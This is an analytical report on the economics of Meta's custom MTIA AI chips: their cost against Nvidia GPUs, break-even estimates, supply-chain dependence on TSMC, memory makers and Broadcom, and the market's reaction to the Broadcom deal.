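The share of power that chips use can be quite different from the share of computing they provide, partly because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Rijo lists MTIA 400 at 1,200 watts, and SiliconANGLE lists MTIA 500 at 1,700. Based on Meta's published specifications, a gigawatt of MTIA 500 therefore has about 1.8 times the peak low-precision speed and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a gigawatt of MTIA 400. Meta's total will still include GPUs from several years earlier, so 14% of the power could provide well over 14% of the computing. Nvidia's newest GPUs will also do more per watt than its old ones.

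The type of work matters more. Andromeda, which picks a few thousand candidates from tens of millions of ads, ran on Nvidia chips and MTIA when Meta presented it in December 2024. By January 2026 it also ran on AMD chips. Meta told investors that this change, together with changes to the models, had nearly tripled its computing efficiency.

Andromeda is probably the best example of Meta's hedge against dependence on Nvidia. If Nvidia's chips become scarce or expensive, Meta can move some of Andromeda's work to MTIA or AMD chips without first rewriting the system.

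Other parts of Meta's advertising business are less well documented and may be less flexible. Meta trains GEM, its largest advertising model, on thousands of GPUs, and its engineers did not mention MTIA when they described the training in November 2025. They transfer what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve live traffic. Meta has not published which chips run each of these models, so, as Rijo points out, nobody outside the company knows what share of its advertising decisions depends on MTIA.

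MTIA's 3 GW would be 14% of Meta's 21 GW, but its share would vary by use. If half of the 21 GW went to inference, the main purpose of the new chips, MTIA would cover 29% of that half, enough to give Meta a real choice of supplier. It would provide almost none of the computing for training large language models, including successors to Muse Wonder, the frontier model Meta launched in October 2026, so it would offer almost no protection against dependence on Nvidia for training.

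The share of Meta's own computing that runs on MTIA could also rise if Meta starts renting out capacity. TechRepublic describes internal discussions about selling spare capacity to rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Those customers would probably want GPUs, because they already have software for them. Meta would then run a larger share of its own work on MTIA, even if the mix of chips in its data centers stayed the same.

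### Nvidia's share and Nvidia's sales

SiliconANGLE took the February deal with Nvidia as a reason to doubt Meta's in-house chips. The size of the deal is weak evidence against them, because a company that wants to quadruple its capacity in two years can need millions of GPUs even if its own chips succeed. The memo also described Iris as an addition to the GPUs Meta buys from Nvidia and AMD.

A rough calculation shows when MTIA would start to reduce Nvidia's sales. Suppose Broadcom delivers 0.5 GW in 2027 and 2.5 GW in 2028, and AMD delivers its 6 GW evenly from 2027 to 2030. The last column is an upper limit for Nvidia because it also includes ordinary servers and rented capacity that uses other chips.

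| Year | Capacity added | MTIA | AMD | Left for Nvidia and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 GW | 0.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 5 GW |
| 2028, if Meta adds 7 GW again | 7 GW | 2.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 3 GW |
| 2028, if Meta doubles again | 14 GW | 2.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 10 GW |

If Meta adds as much capacity in 2028 as in 2027, the capacity left for Nvidia falls by 40% in 2028. MTIA accounts for the whole drop, because AMD's deliveries stay the same. If Meta doubles its capacity again, the amount left for Nvidia also doubles. If Meta adds more than 9 GW in 2028, Nvidia could sell it more equipment than in 2027 despite MTIA. Nvidia's revenue could hold up even if Meta adds less, since newer systems tend to cost more per gigawatt.

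Nvidia's share of the installed equipment would fall in both cases. Assuming it supplied 90% of Meta's 7 GW at the end of 2026, its share two years later would be at most 68% with steady additions, or 76% if Meta doubled again. But the amount of Nvidia equipment would more than double in the slower case, from 6.3 GW to 14.3 GW, and more than triple in the faster one.

Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that no company can become an "AI titan" while it depends on another for chips. Meta will not end that dependence before 2029 at any of these growth rates. A more modest aim would be to make Nvidia compete for part of Meta's chip order each year, and 2.5 GW a year is enough to do that.

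The same amount looks small next to Nvidia's total revenue. If Meta still accounted for 9% of that revenue and cut its purchases from Nvidia by 40%, Nvidia would lose less than 4% of it.

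## Do custom chips cost Meta less than Nvidia's?

Custom chips probably do cost Meta less for the inference work that MTIA suits. Under Bank of America's assumptions, a gigawatt of custom chips costs $8 billion to $10 billion less than a gigawatt of chips bought from others, not counting what Meta pays for the design. But neither Meta nor Broadcom has published the price of an MTIA chip, so every estimate of the saving rests on analysts' figures. Most of the saving could disappear if a chip arrives late or does less useful work than planned.

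### What each route costs

Meta pays for network equipment, servers, a building and electricity whichever chip it buys. The price of an Nvidia GPU covers the design, the manufacturing, the high-bandwidth memory, much of the software and Nvidia's margin. When Meta buys an MTIA chip, it pays Broadcom for the finished product, including memory and Broadcom's margin. It also employs its own chip designers and software engineers, who cost about the same whether Meta deploys ten thousand chips or a million.

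Broadcom's lower margin could explain most of the price gap. In the quarter it reported in September, its semiconductor division had a margin of about 67% on revenue of $20.8 billion, including $12.2 billion from custom chips. If the rest of the division had a margin of 75–80%, the margin on custom chips was roughly 58–61%. At that margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $24,000 to $26,000. At Nvidia's margin of 74.8%, the same chip would sell for almost $40,000, so the custom chip's price is 35–40% lower. Meta doesn't save that full amount, because it does some of the design work for MTIA itself, while Nvidia pays for such work out of its margin.

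Memory offers less scope for savings, since Meta's custom chips and Nvidia's chips use the same kind from the same few manufacturers. On the September call, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said that the growing amount of memory in custom chips was reducing the company's margin, according to StatementDog's transcript. A buyer can save by using less memory, as in the cut-down AMD chip that Shilov described, but Meta is adding memory to its MTIA chips. MTIA 500 can have more than twice as much as MTIA 300.

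### Prices per gigawatt

Analysts usually compare custom chips with Nvidia's by the supplier's revenue per gigawatt. Published figures for custom chips range from $11 billion to $35 billion, largely because they cover different things.

| Billions of dollars per gigawatt | What the figure covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | Broadcom's chips and networking | Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, from Broadcom's forecasts |
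| 15–20 | Broadcom's chips and networking | Investors' rule of thumb in June |
| 20–30 | Broadcom's chips and networking | Hock Tan in September |
| About 25 | Broadcom's chips and networking | Estimate by the bank Mizuho |
| About 26 | Google's TPU systems | Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley, forecast for 2027 |
| 35 | Anthropic's first financed gigawatt of TPUs | Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone |
| About 40 | Equipment from Broadcom's competitors, presumably Nvidia | Rasgon, in a question to Tan |

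In September, Rasgon cited the $40 billion figure and asked Tan whether Broadcom's $11 billion to $12 billion could be right. Tan treated the gap as proof of his case and replied that a custom chip costs "less than half" as much as a GPU. He had made a similar claim about OpenAI's Jalapeño earlier on the call, as CRN reported, but he gave no price for MTIA. The range of $20 billion to $30 billion he gave on the same call is 50–75% of $40 billion, so his figures do not support "less than half".

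The comparison is also uneven. Meta's first order covers chips and networking, Tan said in June (quoted in Richmond, 2026, *Broadcom’s Capital Return Machine Is Getting Bigger*). The $40 billion probably includes complete racks too, whereas Meta has to buy racks for MTIA elsewhere. The $35 billion for Anthropic's gigawatt may be closer to the full cost of a custom system, and it is only an eighth less than $40 billion. But Anthropic uses chips that Google designed, so its figure may include a margin for Google that Meta does not pay.

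These figures give a wide range of possible prices per chip. The MTIA 500 draws 1,700 watts, according to heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*. If the gigawatt powers only the chips, it is enough for about 588,000 of them, and $11.5 billion works out at just under $20,000 each. If it powers the whole data centre, it is enough for about 294,000, and Mizuho's $25 billion works out at $85,000 each. Both prices include a share of the networking. A Blackwell GPU, at $30,000 to $40,000, is well within that range.

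### Bank of America's $8.5 billion

In September 2026, Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. According to *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026), the estimate assumes that Meta adds 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity at a total cost of about $200 billion, that chips make up 60% of that cost, and that Meta's custom chips are about 40% cheaper than equivalents from other companies.

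Multiplying these assumptions gives $48 billion, though Duprey writes that it gives the $8.5 billion. Meta would save $48 billion if every chip it added in 2027 were its own. The bank's $8.5 billion makes sense if only about one gigawatt is MTIA. At $200 billion for 5 to 6 gigawatts, chips from other companies cost $20 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt and Meta's own cost $12 billion to $14 billion, so Meta saves $8 billion to $10 billion for each gigawatt of MTIA.

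One gigawatt is a reasonable assumption, though perhaps not for 2027. Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, said in September that the company had committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips over the next 12 months, according to 杨's *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*. But Broadcom will not start delivering the gigawatt Meta has ordered until the second half of 2027. If Meta installs half a gigawatt of MTIA chips that year, the saving will be closer to $4 billion.

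The assumed prices matter even more. Bank of America's price for custom chips is close to the $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt in Broadcom's forecasts. If Mizuho's $25 billion is right, MTIA would cost more than the other companies' chips in the bank's model. But the model may also underestimate the price of those other chips. If Nvidia charges $40 billion per gigawatt and Broadcom $25 billion, Meta would save up to $15 billion per gigawatt, minus whatever it spends on racks that Nvidia would have included.

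The assumptions that Duprey lists don't include the cost of designing MTIA, so $8.5 billion is probably the saving before that cost is deducted. Because the saving is on investment, it reaches Meta's profits slowly. If Meta writes off the chips over five years, the saving adds about $1.7 billion a year to its profit before tax. *Meta baut eigene KI-Chips* (2026) reports that Bank of America kept its buy rating on Meta's shares when it published the estimate. The bank therefore has some interest in a favourable number, but its assumption of a 40% discount is slightly more cautious than the 44% Meta claims for MTIA 200.

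### How many chips Meta needs to break even

A custom chip pays off once the savings on individual chips have covered the fixed cost of designing it:

**units needed = fixed cost ÷ (cost of GPUs for the same work − cost of one custom chip)**

The table applies Bank of America's inputs to a chip that draws 1,700 watts, with another 1,700 watts for the rest of the data centre. It uses the middle of the bank's range, 5.5 gigawatts for $200 billion, and rounds the results. The electricity price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the five-year life are assumptions. It is also an assumption that MTIA and GPUs do equal work for equal power, although Meta found this roughly true of MTIA 200.

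| Cost over five years | One custom chip | GPUs for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and networking | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| Servers, building and power equipment | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Electricity | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $104,000 | $134,000 |

Each custom chip saves Meta $30,000. Meta doesn't publish what a generation of MTIA costs to develop, but if it spends $2 billion on design, test chips and software, it needs about 67,000 chips, or 0.23 gigawatts, to break even. A gigawatt would be about 294,000 chips and would save $6.8 billion after development costs.

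That is a comfortable margin, but it shrinks quickly when something goes wrong.

| Case | Saving per chip | Fixed cost | Chips needed | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $30,000 | $2 billion | 67,000 | 0.23 |
| Meta cancels one design for each that it deploys | $30,000 | $4 billion | 133,000 | 0.45 |
| Custom chip does 10% less work than planned | $16,600 | $2 billion | 120,000 | 0.41 |
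| Custom chip does 20% less work than planned | $3,200 | $2 billion | 625,000 | 2.1 |
| Custom chip arrives a year late | $9,900 | $2.5 billion | 253,000 | 0.86 |

If the chip does 20% less work than planned, the break-even point rises ninefold. Meta still has to pay for the whole building and all the electricity, so each unit of work costs more even though the chip was cheap. Below about 78% of the planned work, the chip never pays off, however many Meta buys. Low utilisation has the same effect as a slow chip. If Meta keeps its GPUs busy all day but can't find enough suitable work for MTIA at night, the idle hours raise MTIA's cost per unit of work.

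The delayed case assumes that newer GPUs cut the total cost of doing the same work by 15% during a one-year delay, and that Meta spends another $500 million on its engineers in that time. Meta would then need most of its first gigawatt to break even. If the delayed chip also did 10% less work, Meta would never break even. Tan said in June that Broadcom's 2027 shipments would be weighted towards the second half, so even a short delay could push many chips into 2028.

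A delay in finishing the building, however, slightly favours the custom chip because it is cheaper. Tan said in September that he worries about whether customers can install chips promptly once Broadcom has shipped them. If a site has no power, both kinds of chip sit idle, but Meta has $75,000 tied up in GPUs, compared with $45,000 in custom chips.

### What the companies report about cost

Meta's best evidence is still the 44% saving on MTIA 200, because it comes from chips in service. Its claims for the new generation are forecasts. Song says Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia is currently shipping, and he attributes this to how much engineering Meta does itself. That engineering also costs money, and the efficiency claim doesn't show whether Meta has counted it. Meta expects the chips to beat Nvidia's on performance per watt and per dollar, according to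 信報財經新聞's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke*, but Arke will have to compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

Early tests of Arke make a serious shortfall less likely. Meta received the first 12 chips from TSMC on 1 September, and their performance was within 2–3% of its simulations (Abdullahi, 2026, *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027*). Engineers immediately ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. Song found no obvious design flaws but expected months of debugging and tuning. Twelve chips are enough to show that a design works, but too few to show how often chips will fail when hundreds of thousands are in use. MTIA 200 had memory failures in large-scale use.

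Song also said that a chip for both training and inference might cost about 30% more, which would be completely unacceptable when Meta was building several gigawatts of capacity. He named cost as a main reason for cancelling the Olympus training chip. Based on the figures above, a 30% increase would add $13,500 to the price of each custom chip and cut the saving almost by half. Song's explanation is convenient for Meta, since SemiAnalysis blamed an overly ambitious design, but both can be true because ambitious designs are usually expensive.

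Google doesn't publish what its TPUs cost to make or run, but other companies buy them. Meta signed a multibillion-dollar deal for TPUs in early 2026, according to Tech Brew. If Meta is willing to pay a competitor for custom chips, at a price that includes margins for both Google and Broadcom, custom chips can probably compete with GPUs on cost. The evidence is weaker because GPUs are scarce, and a buyer may accept another chip just because it is available.

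The comparison by Xie and colleagues, which favoured Trainium3 over Nvidia's GB300, is the best evidence for Amazon because outsiders made it. But an outside customer's cost depends on the price Amazon charges, and Amazon may accept a low profit on Trainium to win business from Nvidia. Meta pays the full cost of MTIA and has no outside sales to support.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that buyers should compare the cost of the work rather than the price of the chip. A faster GPU needs less space and electricity for each answer it produces, and a more flexible one stays useful when models change. The argument is sound but incomplete. In the example above, the custom chip is 40% cheaper than the GPUs, but its total cost is only 22% lower. If GPUs did 29% more work than MTIA, with power and prices unchanged, the two would cost the same for the same amount of work. Even if Broadcom charged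 nothing for its chips, Meta would still pay $59,000 per chip for servers, the building and electricity.

The argument is stronger when power is scarce. Tan estimated that AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. At that rate, a chip that does 10% less work with the same power would cost its owner $3 billion a year in lost sales per gigawatt, which would cancel the saving of roughly $9 billion in three years. Tan was promoting his customers' prospects, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so Meta's loss would probably be smaller. But Meta is also short of power, so it should care more about work per watt than about chip prices.

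Video encoding, the compression of uploaded videos, is an extremely stable workload because a format stays the same for years, so the flexibility of Nvidia's GPUs has little value there. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's Argos chip does the work of more than 10 million Intel processors for one format and saves Google billions. But Argos replaced ordinary processors, so it doesn't show that a custom chip can save as much when it replaces a GPU.

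Ranking models change faster than video formats, but slowly enough for MTIA to save money. The model that Meta spent eight months moving to MTIA 200 kept changing during the move, but the chip still ended up cheaper than the GPU. Meta's engineers could redesign the model to suit the chip, and they knew that Meta would be ranking advertisements for years.

It is harder for custom chips to pay off when they run chatbots. Suppose an MTIA chip performs as planned for two years, and then a new type of model cuts its output by 40%, compared with a GPU, for the remaining three. Over five years it would do 76% of the planned work, slightly too little to pay off however many chips Meta used. If its output fell by only 20%, Meta would break even at about 144,000 chips, or half a gigawatt. GPUs also keep some resale value because other companies can use them. If Meta could recover 10% of a GPU's $75,000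 cost after five years, the saving on each custom chip would fall from $30,000 to $22,500.

TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) describes Meta as betting on stable workloads and separately replaceable chiplets to lower its costs. Meta has reduced the risk from changing workloads by having its AI research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, tell the chip designers what future models will need. It also aims MTIA at general-purpose inference, excluding services that require extremely fast answers, so the chip doesn't depend on one narrow use.

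Meta can also move work between chips, because the same models run on GPUs and MTIA, according to The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*. If a new model suits MTIA badly, Meta can run it on GPUs and give MTIA an older chatbot or a ranking model. This should be manageable while MTIA is only 14% of Meta's capacity, because there will usually be enough suitable work to fill it. Meta would have far fewer uses for chips designed for the wrong workload if MTIA reached 50%, and Nvidia's argument would then be much stronger.

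### Cheaper GPUs through competition

MTIA could also save Meta money on the GPUs it still buys, through what economists call second-sourcing. A buyer with only one supplier has to pay almost any price below the value of the work. If it has a working alternative, it need not pay more than the cost of that alternative plus the expense of switching. In the example, Meta should pay no more than about $45,000, instead of $75,000, for GPUs to do work that MTIA can do equally well, unless the GPUs' flexibility is worth the difference.

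Even a small discount on GPUs could save Meta billions of dollars. If Meta bought 5 gigawatts of GPUs in a year at about $22 billion per gigawatt, it would spend $110 billion. An 8% discount would save it almost $9 billion, as much as a gigawatt of MTIA saves directly. On the July earnings call, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the chip programme would provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", according to Duprey.

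A second source also has drawbacks. The buyer may lose volume discounts by splitting its orders, and it has to test and support two kinds of equipment. Its threat to buy elsewhere works only if losing the order would hurt the supplier. Nvidia has other customers waiting, and if one of them will pay $75,000 for the equipment, Nvidia would lose $30,000 by matching MTIA's price for Meta. Li also told analysts that Meta's plans were "geared towards maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity", and that goal weakens any threat by Meta to buy fewer chips.

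Neither Nvidia nor Meta has announced a discount. Nvidia forecast a lower margin, but that could reflect its changing mix of products rather than a discount. A clearer concession is NVLink Fusion, the technology that will connect Amazon's Trainium4 to Nvidia's network. It makes it easier for customers to replace Nvidia's GPUs while still buying its networking, and Nvidia would have little reason to offer it if custom chips were no threat.

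AMD has conceded far more. At a share price of $200, the warrant it gave Meta would cover nearly a quarter of Bank of America's assumed cost for bought chips. AMD has a small market share and needs large customers, so it might have offered this even if MTIA didn't exist. Still, the deal shows that a large buyer can get concessions of this size from a supplier that badly wants the order.

Meta's bargaining position also depends on the type of work, because MTIA gives it an alternative to Nvidia for inference, while AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs are better alternatives for training. Asked whether Meta's custom chips challenge Nvidia, Gaurav Gupta of the research firm Gartner told Tech Brew that "to some extent the answer is yes", but he pointed to overall demand. Nvidia can ignore a rival's lower price as long as it sells everything it makes. If supply catches up with demand in 2028, when Broadcom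 expects to deliver most of Meta's three gigawatts, Meta will be able to bargain with chips it already has running.

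## What would Meta still depend on?

Even with three gigawatts of MTIA chips in service, Meta would still depend on TSMC, the memory makers and its electricity suppliers. Its own chips and Nvidia's GPUs are made in the same factories and installed in the same data centers. MTIA protects Meta from Nvidia's decisions but hardly at all from shortages that affect both kinds of chip, and it makes Meta more dependent on Broadcom.

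### Where the two supply chains meet

| Stage | MTIA chip | Nvidia GPU | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Meta | Nvidia | No |
| Physical design and fast connections | Broadcom | Nvidia | No |
| Processor silicon | TSMC | TSMC | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Mainly TSMC | Yes |
| Racks | Meta's design | Nvidia's design | No |
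| Building and power | Meta | Meta | Yes |

Meta's other purchases don't reduce its dependence on TSMC either, because TSMC also makes AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company works with TSMC (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. After examining its customers' finances, building sites and available power, it still found more demand than it could meet, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC benefits when customers fear a shortage, but it is also investing $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It plans to double its 2-nanometre output in 2027, though from a small base, since that process brought in 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, compared with 33% for 3 nanometres.

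Most of the new factories will come too late for Meta's first gigawatt. TSMC's second plant in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Meanwhile, TSMC can push its customers to accept higher prices. Supply-chain sources quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) said the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly. Both Broadcom and Nvidia could pass a TSMC price rise on to Meta.

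Meta's own chips are a small part of this demand. The brokerage Fubon estimates that Google plans to order 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs in 2028, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026). If Meta installs 2.5 gigawatts of MTIA 500 that year, it will need roughly 0.7 million to 1.5 million chips. Meta would probably struggle to get enough capacity on its own, but Broadcom orders capacity for several large customers and says it has secured the supply it needs to meet its forecasts.

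### Packaging

TSMC's main advanced packaging process, CoWoS, connects processors and memory through a thin layer of wiring. TSMC builds this layer on wafers, so the larger the package, the fewer fit on each wafer. TrendForce cites a report that a wafer holds only eight of a chip it calls MTIA-3. If MTIA 500 is equally large, a gigawatt of these chips would take 37,000 to 74,000 packaging wafers, before allowing for defects.

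CoWoS capacity was still tight in December 2026, and Peddie describes packaging as a limit on every supplier of custom AI chips. Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which joins the pieces of silicon through small bridges. MediaTek, Broadcom's rival for Google's orders, supports both processes. A MediaTek chip could therefore let Meta avoid TSMC's packaging lines, though probably not its wafer factories. Intel's process is still unproven at this scale, and MediaTek's managers were asked about rumoured yield problems on their latest earnings call.

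### Memory and power

Memory may be an even tighter limit. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Customers have asked for more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as SK Hynix can ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Of the other two suppliers, Samsung has sold its 2027 output of high-bandwidth memory, and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory under multiyear contracts, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Ate the Memory Market*.

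Memory prices are rising as well. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korea Economic Daily forecast that a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4, the newest type, could go from $600 to $1,300. If MTIA 500 uses HBM4 and Meta pays the same increase per gigabyte, a chip with 512 gigabytes would cost about $10,000 more. For 294,000 chips, the number one gigawatt would power if that covers the whole data centre, the increase would total about $3 billion. GPUs would become more expensive too, so the increase wouldn't necessarily reduce MTIA's advantage over them.

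Meta has limited room to accept slower memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth of its Vera Rubin GPU by 13% so that more of the available memory would qualify. A similar cut would weaken the main reason for using Meta's MTIA 450, because Meta calls memory bandwidth the most important factor in generative inference and doubled it from the MTIA 400.

Meta's contracts with memory makers protect it better than MTIA does. According to the internal memo described by Paul and colleagues, Meta has a long-term agreement with Samsung, though they don't report whether it covers high-bandwidth memory or only the ordinary memory that servers also need. CRN reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers, but this probably refers to ordinary memory, because Broadcom has blamed lower margins on the memory in its custom chips.

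Meta would still depend on electricity, which limits MTIA chips and GPUs equally. A gigawatt could supply about 800,000 homes, and a site without a grid connection can run neither kind of chip. MTIA would ease this limit only if it did more work per watt, which Meta expects of the new generations but has not yet shown in service.

### Which shocks the hedge covers

| Shock | Protection from MTIA |
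|---|---|
| Nvidia raises its prices | Good for inference, very little for training large models |
| Nvidia sends scarce GPUs to other buyers | Good, up to the number of MTIA chips already on order |
| Nvidia's new products suit Meta badly | Good for inference |
| Production in Taiwan stops | None |
| High-bandwidth memory runs short | None |
| A site lacks power | Little or none |

Suppose Meta adds seven gigawatts in 2028, of which MTIA provides 2.5, AMD 1.5 and Nvidia three. If Nvidia delivered 20% less than planned, Meta would lose 0.6 gigawatts. Without MTIA, it would presumably have ordered 5.5 gigawatts from Nvidia and would lose 1.1. But if TSMC's output for all three suppliers fell by 20%, Meta would lose 1.4 gigawatts with or without its own chips. It also couldn't quickly replace missing GPUs with more MTIA chips, because TSMC has little spare capacity.

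Meta's own chips also protect it from Nvidia's product choices. Nvidia decides when to change its racks and cooling, and Meta has to adapt its sites. Adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time", according to the memo. Meta chose to keep the same rack for three generations of its own chips, the MTIA 400, 450 and 500.

If chip production in Taiwan halted, Facebook and Instagram would keep running on the chips Meta already has. But most of Meta's expansion would stop, and the company would have trouble replacing chips that failed. The plants in Arizona will reduce this risk somewhat, but they can't replace Taiwan's much larger capacity, and their wafers still need packaging and memory.

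### Broadcom's hold over later prices

If Meta left Broadcom, it would have to pay for much of the physical design again and wait about two years for the result. That gives Broadcom leverage over the price of the roughly two gigawatts that Meta has not yet ordered, unless the April agreement already fixes later prices.

Using the costs assumed earlier, an MTIA chip costs Meta $45,000 with networking, while GPUs for the same work cost $75,000. Broadcom could in theory raise its price by almost $30,000 before GPUs became cheaper. Even an increase of $5,000 per chip would cost Meta $2.9 billion on two gigawatts, or 588,000 chips. Changing designers, at an assumed cost of $1 billion, would add only $1,700 per chip on the same order. Meta would therefore save money by switching, but it would still pay the increase on chips it needs during the two-year wait. In that time, its best protection against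 Broadcom would be its ability to buy GPUs instead.

Broadcom has reasons not to push Meta that far. It has only six custom-chip customers, and if Meta bought a tenth of the $350 billion of AI chips Broadcom expects to ship in two years, that would be $35 billion. Broadcom expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be its two largest custom-chip customers, but both need outside financing, whereas Meta can pay for its own chips. Broadcom can't sell finished MTIA chips to anyone else. And if it exploited one customer's dependence, the other five would have good reason to find second suppliers.

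For now, Broadcom needs Meta less than these figures suggest. Hock Tan says demand exceeds his forecast, so if Meta ordered less, Broadcom could probably use the freed manufacturing capacity for another customer. Meta will have more bargaining power once supply catches up. Meta is also in an awkward position because Tan advises it on its chip roadmap, which includes how much work to give Broadcom's competitors.

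### MediaTek, Qualcomm, Arm and in-house design

Meta (2026) wrote in March that no single chip could meet all its needs and that it would buy from a range of suppliers. According to press reports, it has already tried to find an alternative to Broadcom for MTIA. Liu and Chen (2025) wrote that MediaTek had reportedly won Meta's order for a new 2nm chip, which would enter mass production in the first half of 2027. By October 2025, Fudzilla (2025) was relaying rumours that the chip, code-named Arke, would go to Broadcom and Marvell instead. Nystedt (2025) wrote that Meta had first favoured MediaTek for its lower cost, and suggested that MediaTek's limited experience with high-performance chips might explain the change. Abdullahi reports that Meta is now working with Broadcom on Arke.

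MediaTek may get another chance to supply Meta. *联发科ASIC拿下谷歌以外“第二大客户”，预计为Meta* (赵, July 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said MediaTek was working with Meta on AI accelerators and that Meta's deals with other companies had not interrupted the project. MediaTek has not named its second custom-chip customer but expects revenue from that customer in 2028, according to *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026). That date would fit a design started in 2026.

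Replacing Broadcom across the MTIA range would take longer. MediaTek's next-generation SerDes circuits should be ready in the second half of 2027, and industry sources expect them to help MediaTek bid for Meta's later chips. Those chips would take two years to develop, so they would arrive in 2029 or later. A 2028 chip would probably have to use MediaTek's existing circuits, which may be good enough for a cheaper inference chip. Google offers an encouraging precedent. According to TrendForce, analysts expect it to keep using both MediaTek and Broadcom through its tenth-generation TPU.

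Qualcomm and Arm can't yet take over Broadcom's work, although Liu listed all three as Meta's chip partners in July. Qualcomm's and Arm's agreements with Meta cover central processors. Qualcomm (2026) plans to start producing its first one, the Dragonfly C1000, in the second half of 2028. Qualcomm also has a deal to supply custom AI accelerators to Amazon, which has committed to buying up to $60 billion of its hardware through 2036, as Lilly (2026) reports in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips*. If Qualcomm delivers those accelerators successfully, Meta will have another possible supplier of them.

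Meta is also taking more design work in-house. Rivos, the start-up it bought, designed processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions that MTIA's cores also use. Rivos's engineers could therefore contribute to MTIA as well as to Phoebe, the separate design due to go to the foundry in 2028. Meta would probably still need to license SerDes circuits from another company. TrendForce reports that Meta has drawn on GUC, a Taiwanese design-services firm, for packaging expertise.

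MTIA's modular design could let Meta switch gradually, giving one chiplet to a new partner and leaving the others with Broadcom, much as Google used MediaTek for the communication die in its Ironwood TPU. But working with several partners costs money, and frequent changes of plan make suppliers wary. Chip designers quoted by 赵 described Meta's approach as scattered.

### A two-year design in a fast-changing field

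Even if every supplier delivers on time, Meta may receive chips that are poorly suited to its models. Its engineers acknowledge that AI workloads can change substantially in the two years a chip often takes to reach production. They respond by using modular parts and producing a new chip about every six months.

Meta's faster design schedule shortens the wait for the next chip, but each chip still takes a long time to reach a data centre. In September 2026, Meta expected to finish designing Astrid (probably MTIA 500) in about a month and install it by the end of 2027, according to 信報財經新聞. Engineers can make few hardware changes during the roughly 14 months in between. If Meta keeps to its schedule of a new design every six months, a new idea would take 14 to 20 months to reach its data centres, or about 17 on average. With a new design only every two years, it would take up to 38 months,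 or about 26 on average.

Meta had MTIA 200 in production in 16 data-centre regions less than nine months after the first silicon arrived, Rijo reports. Meta received the first samples of Arke on 1 September, so at the same pace Arke would meet its target of the first half of 2027.

The six-month cycle offers less protection for large orders. Meta expects to deploy Astrid on a larger scale than Arke, and the gigawatt it has ordered is probably for that chip. If models change in 2028, a better successor will help with later purchases, but hundreds of thousands of Astrid chips will already be on order or in service. Meta could reduce this risk by spreading its purchases evenly over several generations, but smaller runs would make it harder to recover the cost of designing each generation.

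If a custom chip disappoints, Meta can move some work to GPUs, as it did in 2022, when it also redesigned several data centres to suit Nvidia's hardware. Its software now runs on both kinds of chip, so the move should be easier, but Meta would still have to obtain the extra GPUs while TSMC and the memory makers are short of capacity.

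## How much did Broadcom's shares rise on the news, and what did the rise measure?

Broadcom's shares rose 4.19% on 15 April 2026, the first full day of trading after the announcement, adding about $76 billion to the company's market value. Subtracting the general gain in technology or chip shares that day leaves $47 billion to $72 billion. Even the lower figure is well above what Broadcom is likely to earn from the three gigawatts of chips it expects to deliver to Meta. Either investors were valuing much more than those chips, or part of the rise had little to do with Meta.

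### From the announcement to the next close

Broadcom closed at $380.78 on 14 April, up 0.3% on the day, according to daily prices from Stock Alarm, a share-tracking service. Bloomberg Law had reported the deal by 5:55 p.m. in New York, almost two hours after the close. After-hours trading ran until 8 p.m., but few investors trade then, so a handful of orders can shift the price. Journalists who checked the price at different times reported different gains.

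| Report | Gain after hours | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, reprinted by Ubiratã Online | 3% | About $392 (calculated) |
| Benzinga's *Meta, Broadcom Extend Multi-Year AI Chip Partnership* (2026) | 3.02% | $392.26 |
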